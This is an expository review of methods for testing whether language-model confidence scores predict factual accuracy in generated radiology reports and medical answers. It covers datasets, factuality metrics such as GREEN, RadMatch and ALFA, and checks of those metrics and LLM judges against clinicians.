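# Whether Model Confidence Predicts Factual Accuracy in Generated Medical Text

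## What it means for confidence to predict accuracy

Language models now draft radiology reports, summarise patient records and answer medical questions. Some of what they write is wrong, and a clinician who checks every line loses much of the time the model saved. Researchers have therefore developed many ways to give each output a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. Some methods instead give an uncertainty score, which is meant to be lower when the output is more likely to be correct. Confidence predicts accuracy when outputs with higher confidence scores are correct more often.

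Suppose a model drafts reports for 100 chest X-rays. A detector, which is any method that scores confidence in order to find wrong outputs, ranks the drafts from most to least confident. The hospital would like to check the top 20 less thoroughly, so it needs to know whether they are safer than the bottom 20. Radiologists review both groups and accept 16 reports from the top (80%) and 11 from the bottom (55%). With groups this small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +53 percentage points, so the ranking could still be useless. The hospital also has to decide what counts as acceptable, since drafts can contain different kinds of errors, such as missing a rib fracture or putting a small pocket of fluid on the wrong side.

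The radiologists are judging factual accuracy, which is how far an output agrees with the evidence it should be based on, such as an image, a patient record or medical knowledge. Most published tests of detectors use open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. A vision-language model works in the same way but takes an image as well as text as its input. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, write the probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x_q* about an image *x_v* as a product:

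$$P(s \mid x_v, x_q) = \prod_j P(s_j \mid s_{<j}, x_v, x_q)$$

Here *s_j* is the token in position *j* and *s_{<j}* is everything before it. If the four tokens of "No pleural effusion." (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung) have probabilities of 0.70, 0.90, 0.99 and 0.95, their product is about 0.59. The first token carries almost all the medical content, because "effusion" is the usual word after "pleural". The model could also have made the same claim by writing "The pleural spaces are clear", so the claim's probability is spread over several wordings. The product therefore measures how expected this wording was, not the chance that the patient has no fluid. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in its subtitle, which distinguishes next-word probability from pre-test probability, the chance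 of disease before a test result comes in.

A reader of the finished report can't see the model's probabilities. A word the model chose at 51% looks the same as one it chose at 99%, and a model that has learned the style of thousands of reports writes its errors in that style too. Hedged phrases are also an unreliable guide. Radiologists write that infection "cannot be excluded" when they are unsure, but a model may copy the phrase as a matter of style, regardless of its own probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing hard exam questions. Training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so the model writes the guess as it would any other answer.

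Researchers call many of these errors hallucinations, but they define the term differently. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use it for any misleading medical content that a model generates. Liao and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the visual evidence. A workable definition between the two is generated content that the evidence contradicts or does not support. A missed fracture is not a hallucination under that definition, because the model generated nothing about it, but it still lowers the report's factual accuracy. A detector that checks only for hallucinations could therefore pass a report with a dangerous omission.

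### Ranking quality and calibration

Ranking quality, also called discrimination, is how well a confidence score places correct outputs above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a score is well calibrated, outputs given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A score can have either property without the other.

A model could answer 100 questions, get 60 right, and assign 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its ranking would be perfect, because a cut-off at 98.5% would keep all the right answers and remove all the wrong ones. But it would be poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 98.6% and an accuracy of 60%. A second model that also gets 60 right but assigns 60% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence scores would not help anyone find the 40 errors.

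The hospital with 100 drafts mainly needs ranking quality, because it has to decide which reports need the most attention. A clinician who sees "90%" next to a diagnosis and must decide whether to order another test needs calibration. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* describes how overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations and how underconfidence can make a useful system less useful and less trusted.

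Calibration is usually easier to repair than ranking. With enough labelled cases, a hospital can learn a new scale for the scores without changing the order of the outputs, but this rescaling cannot fix a bad order. Many confidence scores are not probabilities. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much repeated answers to one question differ in meaning, so its calibration can't be measured until someone converts it into a probability.

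Some evidence suggests that models' confidence carries usable information about their accuracy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. On clinical problems, however, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1, Gemini-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident despite low accuracy, and that smaller models such as GPT4o-mini were worse. This overconfidence shows poor calibration, but it doesn't establish whether the answers with the highest confidence were right more often than the rest.

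### The kinds of text and their references

To label an output as right or wrong, a tester needs a reference answer or report, usually written by a clinician, to treat as the truth. Labeling is much easier for some kinds of text than for others.

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the model's choice can be checked against an answer key. One question in *What Disease Does This Patient Have?*, the paper that introduced the MedQA dataset, describes a 27-year-old man with painful urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture, and offers four possible causes.

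Marking free-text answers requires judgement. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) marked such answers by hand in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. For the question "where is the lesion?" they accepted both "right lung" and "right upper lobe", but when the question asked which lobe, "right lung" earned half a point. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) point out in *SLAKE* that open-ended questions about images, like these, are generally harder than closed-ended ones, which have a fixed set of options such as yes and no.

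A radiology report makes many statements and has no single right wording. Its findings section describes the image, and its impression section summarizes what matters most. A draft with ten correct statements and one invented one has no obvious overall label, so some researchers split reports into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can judge true or false on their own. Others grade the whole report with a factuality metric such as GREEN, a language model trained to count errors against a reference report. The confidence score therefore has to predict either whether each claim is true or what grade the whole report receives.

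Clinical summaries are based on the patient's record. Kim and colleagues asked physicians to mark errors in model responses to published case records, and one response misreported an irregular pulse among the emergency department findings. A reader can quickly check such a detail against the record, but has no reason to do so if they trust the summary.

Seven public datasets recur in the published tests:

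- MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 chest X-ray images from 65,379 patients at a Boston hospital, with reports that radiologists wrote during routine care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR*, describe how they built it).
- CheXpert Plus pairs 223,228 chest X-ray images with reports and covers 64,725 patients, according to Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*.
- IU-Xray comes from Indiana hospitals, where Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues (2015), in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval*, collected 3,996 reports and 8,121 images; the version in *CCS* (2026) is slightly smaller, at 3,955 reports and 7,470 images.
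- VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions on 315 radiology images, all written by clinical trainees. About half of the answers are yes or no.
- SLAKE has 14,028 questions, in English and Chinese, on 642 CT, MRI and X-ray images. Doctors wrote them with the help of templates.
- PathVQA has 32,799 questions on 4,998 pathology images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, used software to turn captions into questions and then proofread the results.
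- MedQA takes its questions from medical board exams. The preprint, *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2021), counts 12,723 in English and about 48,000 in Chinese.

Tests often use only a small part of a dataset. The official CheXpert Plus test set is not public, so Liao and colleagues used the 234 samples in the dataset's validation set. They kept 200 questions from VQA-RAD.

### The three parts of a test

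Every test of a detector combines a confidence score, an accuracy label for each output, and a statistic that relates the two. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* has a typical design. For each question about an image, the model gave 15 answers at high temperature, which makes token choice more random, and the spread of meanings among those answers served as the confidence score. The model also gave one answer at low temperature, which a GPT-based check labeled by comparing it with the reference. The researchers then measured accuracy on only the questions whose spread was at or below a cut-off, first 0.6 and then 0.3.

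A fault in any of these parts can create a relationship that does not exist or hide one that does.

The confidence score may track how ordinary a case is. Reports on normal chests repeat stock phrases, and a model may assign high probability to "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" whatever the image shows. If most patients are healthy, those confident reports are mostly correct, and the score appears to detect errors well. Among sicker patients, some reports with the same phrases would miss disease. The mix of patients can differ even within one dataset. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a release in which 89.1% of the test studies have a finding, compared with 76.5% of the training studies.

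A model that saw the test images during training may be both confident and correct on them, but this is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) does not use VQA-RAD's official split into training and test questions because of such leakage. Liao and colleagues changed the split of a dataset built on MIMIC-CXR because several medical models had trained on MIMIC-CXR images.

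The label can be wrong because the reference can be wrong. Chambon and colleagues tested programs that read a report and mark 14 conditions as present or absent. The best program reached an F1 score of 0.93 (1 is perfect) against radiologists who had read the reports. Against radiologists who had read only the images, no program scored above 0.44. The image comparison covered only 154 samples, and the radiologists who wrote the original reports often had the patient's history and earlier scans. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a draft can describe the image correctly and still disagree with the reference.

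References can also express uncertainty. The labelling tools behind MIMIC-CXR-JPG marked pneumonia as uncertain in 17,789 training studies and as present in 15,769. The tools overstate the uncertainty, since a radiologist who reviewed 687 reports agreed with fewer than half of their "uncertain" labels for pneumonia. But when the reference really is uncertain, a draft that says "pneumonia" is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the tester has to choose a rule for scoring it.

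Random errors in the labels tend to make the relationship between confidence and accuracy look weaker. If half the outputs are correct and the labeller mislabels one in five at random, a score that always ranks correct outputs above wrong ones will appear to do so only about 80% of the time. Errors that affect both the labels and the scores can make the relationship look stronger than it is. Liao and colleagues, for example, use the language model DeepSeek-V3 to split reports into claims for scoring and again to label those claims, so a mistake in the splitting could affect both the scores and the labels.

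The statistic can mislead even when the scores and labels are sound. Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, all with confidence 0.9 and 80% answered correctly, and 100 open-ended questions, all with confidence 0.6 and 40% answered correctly. Within each group, the score does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. But when the groups are pooled, a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, only because the yes/no questions are easier and have higher scores. Liao and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only on open-ended questions.

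## Building a measure of factual accuracy

Clinicians can label a few hundred outputs for accuracy by hand, but larger tests use a factuality metric. Every metric depends on decisions about what counts as an error, and those decisions affect which detector appears to work. For example, if a metric ignores missing findings, a detector can score well by giving high confidence to short, cautious drafts.

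### Evidence and unit

The best evidence for checking a generated radiology report is the image. Most metrics instead compare the generated report with the radiologist's, so the radiologist's omissions and errors affect the score. To check an answer to a general medical question, the tester has to get evidence from an answer key, a web search or another model.

The tester also has to choose how much text to judge at a time. Giving a whole report one label is simple, but long reports usually contain some error. If a report makes ten statements and each has an independent 90% chance of being correct, only 35% of such reports will be free of errors. Even a short sentence can be partly right, since "Moderate left effusion without pneumothorax" makes two statements that can be right or wrong separately.

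Many recent metrics therefore score atomic claims, though people differ in how they split text into claims. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) defines a finding as the smallest part of a report that can have a clinical consequence, such as "small left pleural effusion". A finer split might turn that phrase into three claims (there is an effusion, it is small, it is on the left), and a draft with the wrong side would then be scored two-thirds correct.

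### Omissions, severity and hedging

Precision is the share of a draft's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference's findings that the draft includes. A draft that says only that there is no pneumothorax (air around the lung) has perfect precision for most patients, even if it omits a patient's pneumonia.

Corbière and colleagues show why a measure should count both invented and missed findings. They wrote a fixed template that lists only normal findings and used it as the report for every patient. The template invents no disease, so no model could beat it if only invented disease counted. Even when missed findings counted too, 38 of 41 test runs with models that write CT reports had a statistically higher number of significant errors than the template. The models conveyed at most 38% of the significant findings in the references and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported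 significant claims per report.

Some errors do more harm than others. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores each sentence of a report from 0 for a catastrophic hallucination, such as an invented organ, to 1 for a correct statement, with 0.8 for a minor hallucination, and then averages the scores. A ten-sentence report with one catastrophic error therefore gets 0.9, the same as a report of that length with five minor errors about how the image was taken. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) argues more generally that a single number can penalise a dangerous error and a harmless one equally. It uses ReEvalMed, a benchmark with 200 cases that test whether a metric catches clinically significant errors and 200 that test whether it tolerates harmless variation.

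The rule for hedged wording matters too, because "possible pneumonia" may lead to another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to treatment.

Models often change how certain a statement sounds. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 1,200 clinical documents. It marks 9,184 mentions of conditions and other clinical findings at five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check for. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise the documents for clinicians and to rewrite them for patients. When a condition appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level 34% to 46% of the time and stated it as definite 38% to 45% of the time. Telling the models to preserve uncertainty raised the best rate of keeping the original level to 63%.

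About a third of the marked mentions are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", so these figures cover lost negations as well as lost hedges. The marking was also automatic, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. Still, the benchmark exposes a weakness in ordinary metrics. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, stayed at around 82% in every condition, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the changes.

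### From word overlap to RadCliQ

The oldest metrics in use, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summarisation. They measure how many words and word sequences two texts share, so they handle negation badly. Suppose the reference is "There is no pleural effusion". The false draft "There is a pleural effusion" shares four of its five words with the reference and scores 0.8 on single words, while the correct draft "The pleural spaces are clear" shares one and scores 0.2. Counting pairs of neighbouring words gives 0.5 and 0.

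BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it handles paraphrase better. According to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" could get a high BERTScore. The review also warns that the metric may reward plausible but wrong statements.

Other metrics extract the medical content first. The program CheXbert labels 14 conditions in a report, so it can tell "no effusion" from "effusion", but it overlooks anything outside its list. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more detailed scheme and software trained on reports that radiologists had annotated. The software marks words for anatomy and observations, and labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent. It then links the words with three relations: one observation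 suggests another, an observation is located at a body part, or one word modifies another.

The RadGraph F1 score compares the resulting graphs for the draft and the reference. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the calculation. Software counts the entities that match in both text and label, then the relations that match in type and in the entities they connect. It computes one F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for entities and another for relations, then averages them.

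For "There is no pleural effusion", the graph labels "pleural" as anatomy and "effusion" as an absent observation located there. In the false draft, "pleural" matches but "effusion" does not, because its label is now "present". The entity score is 0.5 and the relation score is 0, so RadGraph F1 is 0.25. Negation errors now lower the score, as do omissions, because a missing finding lowers recall. Hedges are handled crudely, since the drafts "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" lose the same amount against a reference of "possible pneumonia". Paraphrases still lower the score because entities have to match in wording.

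*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives typical RadGraph F1 scores of about 0.15 to 0.49 for recent chest X-ray systems. It argues that even a perfectly faithful report would score well below 1, because the extraction software makes mistakes. But an exact copy of the reference would score 1, since the software would make the same mistakes on both texts. A low score can therefore result from different wording as well as false content.

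RadCliQ combines several of these metrics to predict how many errors radiologists would count. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists its parts as BLEU, BERTScore, similarity between CheXbert representations, and RadGraph F1. Its single score doesn't show which finding was wrong.

### GREEN

GREEN names the errors as well as counting them. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare a draft with a reference report. Its training data came from 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had compared. The researchers made the pairs in five ways, which included matching reports at random, removing and shuffling sentences, and altering the size or location of findings. The trained model sorts errors into six types:

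- a finding that is not in the reference;
- a missing finding;
- a wrong location;
- a wrong severity;
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make;
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan.

Within each type, the model counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. Only the significant ones enter the score:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}}$$

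If there are no matched findings, the score is 0, whether the draft has one error or ten. All significant errors have equal weight, so a draft with nine matched findings and one significant error scores 0.9 whether the error is a missed life-threatening pneumothorax or a small effusion reported on the wrong side. None of the six error types covers certainty, so the language model has no rule for scoring words like "possible".

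*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reprints GREEN's prompt, which tells the model to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. Taken literally, this instruction would exclude invented and missing findings, which are two of the six error types.

Matched findings raise the GREEN score, so longer reports can score higher. Corbière and colleagues cite CheXalign, a project that used GREEN as a reward in training. The reports that GREEN rewarded were up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repeated text.

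### CRIMSON and RadMatch

Two metrics from 2026 try to fix these problems in different ways. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, use GPT-5.2 to extract only the abnormal findings, so a draft gains nothing from a long list of normal ones. Each finding gets a weight:

- 1 if it is urgent;
- 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent;
- 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording;
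- 0 if it is harmless or expected.

The weight can depend on the patient. Calcium in the aorta gets 0 at age 75 but may get 0.5 at age 25. For most reports with abnormal findings, the score is

$$\text{CRIMSON} = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

where *W* is the total weight of the reference's findings, *F* is the weight of the findings the draft invented, and *C* is the credit for findings it got right. A matched finding of weight *w* earns *w*²/(*w* + *E*), where *E* is 0.5 for each significant mistake in a detail such as location, size or certainty. A score of 0 means the draft is worth no more than a normal template. Negative scores, which a second formula keeps above −1, mean it is worse.

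CRIMSON leaves out normal findings, so it can overlook an important omission. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung's arteries, then "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in the report, but CRIMSON does not lower a draft's score for omitting it.

RadMatch, a metric by Corbière and colleagues, keeps normal findings and treats that omission as critical. A language model extracts findings from each report and matches them. Rules and the model then grade ten attributes, including certainty. RadMatch counts it as an error when a draft hedges a critical finding that the reference states firmly. Lesser hedges can count as minor differences, which do not add to the error count. The main result is the number of significant errors, with separate totals for missed and unsupported findings. Each error is tied to a specific finding, so a radiologist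 can check it.

Repetition does not improve a count of errors, but the count tends to be higher for sicker patients because they have more findings to miss. The normal template averaged 0.38 significant errors per report on IU-Xray, where most chests are normal, and 5.34 on a dataset of abdominal CT scans. A tester therefore has to check the mix of patients here too.

Corbière and colleagues also describe RadFact, an earlier metric that splits both reports into single-finding phrases and checks whether each report supports the phrases in the other. RadFact covers both invented and missing findings but does not weight them by severity.

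### ALFA

Liao and colleagues wanted a metric that would work for short answers as well as reports, and for pathology as well as radiology. Theirs, ALFA, stands for "alignment ratio of atomic facts" and has three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 splits the reference into atomic facts and the output into atomic claims. It also separates reference facts that answer the question from those that only give background.
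2. It compares each claim with the reference facts. A claim is matched if it agrees with them, hallucinated if the reference contradicts or does not support it, and extraneous if it adds information that the reference does not mention.
3. The number of claims in each group, divided by the total number of claims in the output, gives three shares.

Tests of detectors then use the hallucinated share as the accuracy label. The calculation does not include the number of facts in the reference, so omitting a finding does not change the share.

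An invented example shows how this measure differs from GREEN. The reference report reads: "The heart is mildly enlarged. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. There is a nodule in the right upper lobe." The draft reads: "The heart is mildly enlarged. There is a small right pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax. The ribs are intact."

| Statement | GREEN | ALFA |
|---|---|---|
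| Heart mildly enlarged | Matched | Matched |
| Small effusion, on the wrong side | Significant location error | Hallucinated |
| No pneumothorax | Matched | Matched |
| Ribs intact, not in the reference | Not counted | Extraneous |
| Lung nodule, missing from the draft | Significant omission | Not counted |

GREEN counts two matched findings and two significant errors, so its score is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. ALFA gives 50% matched, 25% hallucinated and 25% extraneous.

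Suppose a second patient has no nodule, the reference is otherwise the same, and the model writes the same draft. The GREEN score rises to 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67, while the ALFA shares don't change. With weights of 0.25 for the heart and 0.5 each for the effusion and the nodule, the CRIMSON score also rises, from 0.40 for the first patient to 0.67 for the second.

Failing to flag the missed nodule would not lower a detector's score in a test that used ALFA labels, so such a test cannot show which reports a radiologist can check less carefully.

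### Claims that the reference does not mention

ALFA's definitions overlap. The statement about the ribs is extraneous because it adds information, but it could also count as hallucinated because the reference does not support it. DeepSeek-V3 has to choose one label, and the choice can greatly change the measured error rate. On IU-Xray, Liao and colleagues found that 46% of MedGemma-4B's claims were matched, 10% were hallucinated and 44% were extraneous. Counting extraneous claims as errors would raise the error rate from 10% to 54%. The published shares are also only approximate. Those for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B on the same dataset add up to 106%, although by definition they should total 100%.

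A radiologist may leave a finding out of a report because it is normal, because it is harmless at the patient's age, or because they missed it. RadMatch treats any abnormality the radiologist didn't mention as absent, so it counts an extra abnormal finding in the generated report as an error, but not an extra normal one such as intact ribs.

Some evidence supports that rule. Corbière and colleagues found that a CT model called Merlin reported a previous hysterectomy in 84% of scans in one dataset, and in 86% of those where the reference described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 57% of the scans where the reference mentioned it and in 49% of those where it did not. These models seem to produce the phrases largely regardless of what the scan shows. But some extraneous claims will describe real findings that the radiologist omitted,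 and only someone who looks at the image can tell which. A tester without access to radiologists can at least report results both with and without extraneous claims counted as errors.

### Text without an image

Answers to general medical questions often have no reference to check them against. *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write questions from 2,519 biomedical research papers and kept 8,573 that made sense without the paper. Software removes repeated and unfinished sentences from a model's answer, and GPT-4o splits the rest into atomic claims. A model with web access, built on Llama 3 8B, then labels each claim true or false. An answer's score is the share of its claims labeled true, and a model's DAHL score is the average over its answers. The published scores run from 0.74 for MPT 7B to 0.94 for GPT-4o.

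DAHL measures only precision. It has no list of facts that a good answer should contain, so an answer consisting of one safe, true sentence scores 1. It also excludes replies such as "I don't know" from the calculation. This is reasonable for measuring false statements, but it removes outputs that a clinician would find useless, so a tester should decide separately how a confidence score should treat them.

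### Datasets with planted errors

A tester can avoid labelling model outputs by starting with text that is known to be correct and adding mistakes. Mehenni and Zouaq (2025), in *MedHal*, did this with five existing datasets. They call a statement factual if the accompanying text or established medical knowledge confirms everything in it. To make false statements, they used a different method for each kind of source:

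- For exam questions, a language model turned a wrong answer option into a statement.
- For clinical notes, they swapped details between patients, so a 10-year-old girl became 16.
- For pairs of sentences already labelled as contradictory, they used the contradicting sentence.
- For summaries of research papers, a language model rewrote one sentence to say something false.

The training set has 313,920 statements and the test set has 17,443. True and false statements are paired to balance their numbers, so errors are far more common than they would be in a good model's output.

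*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses errors designed to be hard to spot. For each of 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a dataset based on research abstracts, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a wrong answer that resembled the right one. Three other language models tried to pick the right answer from the two. The researchers labelled a wrong answer easy if it fooled one model, medium if it fooled two and hard if it fooled all three. If repeated attempts fooled none of them, the researchers kept the attempt most similar to the right answer and labelled it easy.

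MedHallu defines hallucination broadly. About 12% of its wrong answers are classed as incomplete information, which the paper illustrates with "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an answer to how penicillin treats strep throat. The sentence is true, and DAHL would give it a full score. Another 76% misinterpret the question, as in the paper's example of an accurate but irrelevant statement about vitamin C. A detector could therefore do poorly on MedHallu because it checks only whether statements are true, not whether they answer the question.

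Planted errors are useful because the tester knows what is wrong and where. However, the model under test did not write them, so the token probabilities it assigns to them may not reflect how confident it is when it makes its own mistakes.

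## Checking the measure against clinicians

A factuality metric substitutes for a clinician's judgement, so a tester has to find out how often the two agree before using the metric to grade a detector. Usually, clinicians count or mark the errors in a sample of outputs, the metric scores the same outputs, and the tester compares the results.

When the metric and the clinicians both give each report a number, the comparison is usually a correlation. Kendall's tau, a common choice, is the share of all pairs of reports that the metric and the clinicians put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no relationship. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.63 means that the two orders match for about four pairs in five.

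When both sides choose a label, such as "acceptable" or "problematic", testers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of outputs on which the two sides agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own rate of "problematic" labels but assigned them at random. If a metric and a radiologist each accept 90 of 100 reports and agree on 84 of the 100, *p_o* is 0.84 and *p_e* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore only 0.11, despite the high raw agreement.

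Both statistics depend on the sample. A metric can have a high correlation because it separates terrible reports from good ones, even if it can't rank a single model's mostly decent drafts.

### GREEN and the radiologists

Ostmeier and colleagues validated GREEN on ReXVal, a public dataset of 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports from 50 MIMIC-CXR cases. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in each pair, sorted them into the same six types as GREEN, and classed them as significant or insignificant. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automatic score and the radiologists' total error count.

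| Score | Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors GREEN found | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.56 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

In the same comparison, agreement between radiologists was 0.81, so GREEN's error count did about as well as a radiologist. That benchmark is uncertain, though, because elsewhere the paper reports agreement of 0.48 to 0.64 between radiologists on the same examples.

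The GREEN score did less well than the error count, and its interval overlaps with RadCliQ's. Part of the gap arises because the radiologists' total includes insignificant errors, which the GREEN score ignores, and because the score also rises with the number of matched findings.

GREEN was weaker on individual error types. It counted significant invented findings with 34% accuracy and significant missing findings with 38%, compared with 54% to 68% for the other four types. A tester who wants to label only hallucinations would rely on the count of invented findings, which is the least accurate of the six counts.

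A second test was closer to a detector's task of ranking drafts from the same model. For each of 100 chest X-rays, two radiologists chose which of two reports from one image-captioning model they preferred. Among the cases where the radiologists agreed, GREEN gave the preferred report the higher score 62% of the time. The 95% interval, 49% to 75%, includes the 50% expected by chance. GREEN did better when the radiologists were more confident in their choice.

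Counting errors still seems to help. GPT-4 matched the radiologists' preference only 23% of the time when the researchers asked it directly which report was better. When they applied the GREEN formula to GPT-4's error counts, the figure rose to 68%.

### Other kinds of medical text

The validation on ReXVal covers only chest X-ray reports. Ostmeier and colleagues also tried GREEN on 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, where it miscounted significant errors by an average of 5.3, compared with an average error count of 9.2. Further training on reports from other types of scan reduced the miscount to 3.1.

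*Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless used GREEN to decide which short answers about radiology images were hallucinations. One peer reviewer objected that the work lacked a comparison with experts. The researchers replied that, among several metrics, GREEN had shown the strongest agreement with radiologists. But if that agreement comes from whole reports, it is only indirect evidence about answers of a few words. The reviewer also asked for a test on pathology images, and the researchers answered that GREEN "cannot generalize to other domains".

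Liao and colleagues later measured this weakness when they introduced ALFA. They used GREEN and ALFA to grade 200 answers from the model HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, 100 to radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 100 to pathology questions from PathVQA. Manual inspection found that GREEN graded 93% of the radiology answers and 76% of the pathology answers correctly, while ALFA graded 99% and 93% correctly.

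In pathology, GREEN made 24 mistakes and ALFA made 7, which is a clear difference. The radiology result, 7 mistakes against 1, is weaker evidence because it could be partly luck. Liao and colleagues ran this check on their own metric, and they do not say who inspected the verdicts or whether the inspectors knew which metric had produced them. People may also be more likely to accept a plausible verdict they are shown than to reach the same verdict on their own.

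The check included no radiology reports, although ALFA also supplies the labels for the paper's experiments on reports.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers ask a general language model to judge each output instead of using a purpose-built metric. How well this works depends heavily on what the model has to judge.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports one of the best results, but on a narrow task. Clinicians listed the key facts that a summary of a hospital stay should contain, and several language models voted on whether each fact appeared in a generated summary. The models' majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81. Whether a fact appears in a summary is a question with a fairly definite answer. The check also covers only omissions, so a summary could include every key fact, add an invented diagnosis and still pass.

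Broader judgements are harder for AI judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison by Williams and colleagues in which five AI judges and a group of clinicians rated outputs on eleven criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

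A judge can also catch every bad output and still wrongly flag many good ones. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), an AI judge and three physicians labelled 120 responses from clinical language models as safe or unsafe. The judge flagged every response that most of the physicians considered unsafe, which was 6.7% of the total. But it flagged 44% of all responses, so only 15% of its "unsafe" labels matched the physicians' majority.

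The same study shows that clinicians' labels need checking too. One physician labelled 5.8% of the first set of responses unsafe, then 87.8% of a second set of 90, giving nearly identical reasons for 79 of those 90 labels. The researchers excluded this physician's labels for the second set. The other two physicians agreed on 97.1% of the responses they felt able to judge.

Panels of physicians can also differ in how strict they are. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) introduces PrecepTron, a judge built on the open model Qwen3-32B and trained on physicians' scores from several earlier studies. A tester can adjust it to a particular panel with a few scored examples. This could correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient, but the judge would also miss the errors that the panel misses.

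### The ClinTrust study

*Confidence Is Not Probability*, a preprint from July 2026, shows how much the choice of judge can change a detector's results. The researchers built 500 summarisation tasks from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and used four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B) to generate 2,000 summaries. They also collected 1,500 repeat samples to see how consistent the summaries were.

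The ClinTrust detector uses 26 features to predict whether a summary is reliable. They measure how much of the record the summary includes, whether the record supports the summary's statements, whether its numbers are right, and whether repeated summaries agree.

Codex-GPT-5 provided the main labels, and two board-certified physicians labelled 200 of the summaries. Phi-4, which had written some of the summaries, also judged them. Codex-GPT-5 labelled 93.4% of summaries as problematic, the physicians 59.5%, and Phi-4 10.5%. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.009 to 0.151.

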